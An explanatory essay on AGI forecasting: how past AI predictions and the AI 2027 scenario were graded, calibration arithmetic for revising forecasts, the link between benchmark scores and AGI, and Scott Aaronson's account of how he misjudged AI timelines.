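The annual State of AI Report made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, each for the following year. By its own count, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. A hit rate is weak evidence of calibration unless each prediction came with a probability, because a forecaster can raise it by choosing easier questions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as undecided, and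 one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concerned compute, so they preferred to average by category.

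Results varied greatly between categories. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% task horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on a graph the forecasters had published, which contained an error. The grade for that category therefore depends on which of the two counts as the prediction.

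At 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and the research workforce moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The delays are short because the scenario covers less than three years. Its ending would come thirty years after publication only if progress ran at about 9% of the predicted pace.

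The graders wrote the scenario themselves, which is a reason for caution, though they published their calculations and gave themselves a mediocre grade. They also thought most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. For example, it had predicted that coding agents would become useful while agents for personal errands struggled to find users.

### What repeated revisions imply

Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go. If they expect next year's evidence to make AGI by 2050 look more likely, they have a reason to raise their estimate now. More exactly, their current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

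Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and thinks next year's news has a 75% chance of raising this to 50%. The other 25% of the time, the news must lower it to 10%, because 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%. Several small moves in the same direction therefore don't prove that a forecaster made a mistake, since they might be the usual result, with an occasional large move the other way.

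This rule applies to probabilities, not to median years. If a year passes with no AGI and no other news, the median year should move slightly later, because the forecaster can rule out the year that passed. In the constant-chance example with a thirty-year median, the chance of AGI by the original median date falls from 50% to 48.8% after one uneventful year. The survey medians instead moved nineteen years earlier between 2016 and 2024, so the respondents must have received news that more than offset this effect.

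The number of revisions is weak evidence of a consistent error. The four AI Impacts surveys give only three revisions, and three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. The different forecasting groups also aren't independent, since they all heard about ChatGPT and the same new models. The size of the revisions is stronger evidence, as is the way experts and superforecasters keep underestimating short-term results. If people adjust only halfway each time strong evidence appears, the next revision will tend to go in the same direction. Anyone who thinks this is happening has reason to move their own date earlier without waiting for the next survey.

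It is harder to say by how much. From 2016 to 2024, the HLMI median moved about 2.4 years earlier per calendar year. If that trend continued, the predicted date would be the current year by about 2029. But extending the trend in Good's forecasts in 1970 would have implied that his machine would never arrive, because his predicted date was moving later by more than a year per year. Extending the trend would also have misled someone watching the Metaculus forecasts in mid-2025, just before they moved later.

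Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project say that their forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and the updates that followed. Calibrated forecasts should look more like this than like a steady drift in one direction, but such large swings may also mean that the group gives too much weight to the latest evidence.

### From benchmark scores to AGI

Forecasting when AGI will arrive requires judging what benchmark scores mean for real work, and people who agree about the scores can disagree about that. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. An important part of their disagreement is how closely progress on benchmarks tracks progress toward AGI.

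Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, and both gave the same probability to a benchmark result that has now occurred. The result is no reason to prefer either date. If the first had given the result a 40% chance and the second 30%, someone who had trusted them equally should now favor the first by only 57% to 43%.

The two kinds of forecast also call for different skills. Armstrong and Sotala explain that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and learn quickly whether they were right. Benchmark forecasters can extend a recent trend and get an answer within a year, whereas nobody has ever had feedback on an AGI date. Armstrong and Sotala also say that people can estimate fairly well how long steady work will take, but not when a new insight will come. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a major open problem. Success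 at predicting benchmark scores is relevant to predicting AGI if AGI needs only more of the work that has been raising those scores, but much less relevant if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Uncertainty in the exponent

Doubting every forecast can also be a mistake, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said he knew of nothing that ruled out superhuman AI but that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that for all he knew, it could take thousands of years. By 2023 he thought he should have taken seriously the possibility that AI would transform civilization within a decade.

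In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson partly defends his earlier view, arguing that hardly anyone foresaw what larger neural networks would do and that Yudkowsky himself seemed to expect a revolutionary discovery instead. Aaronson still knows of no principle that should have led him to the right answer. In 2014 he had the idea that training a chatbot on all the internet's text should work much better than existing methods, but he assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying it.

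He thinks his mistake was to demand proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay much the same. He meant to express extreme uncertainty, but in practice he treated "it might take thousands of years" as "it won't happen soon".

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose someone in 2009 thought superhuman AI would take between one year and 10,000 years, and considered each factor of ten (one to ten years, ten to a hundred, and so on) equally likely. That person would have given it a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and about a 37% chance within thirty. Raising the upper limit to a million years lowers the thirty-year figure only to about 25%.
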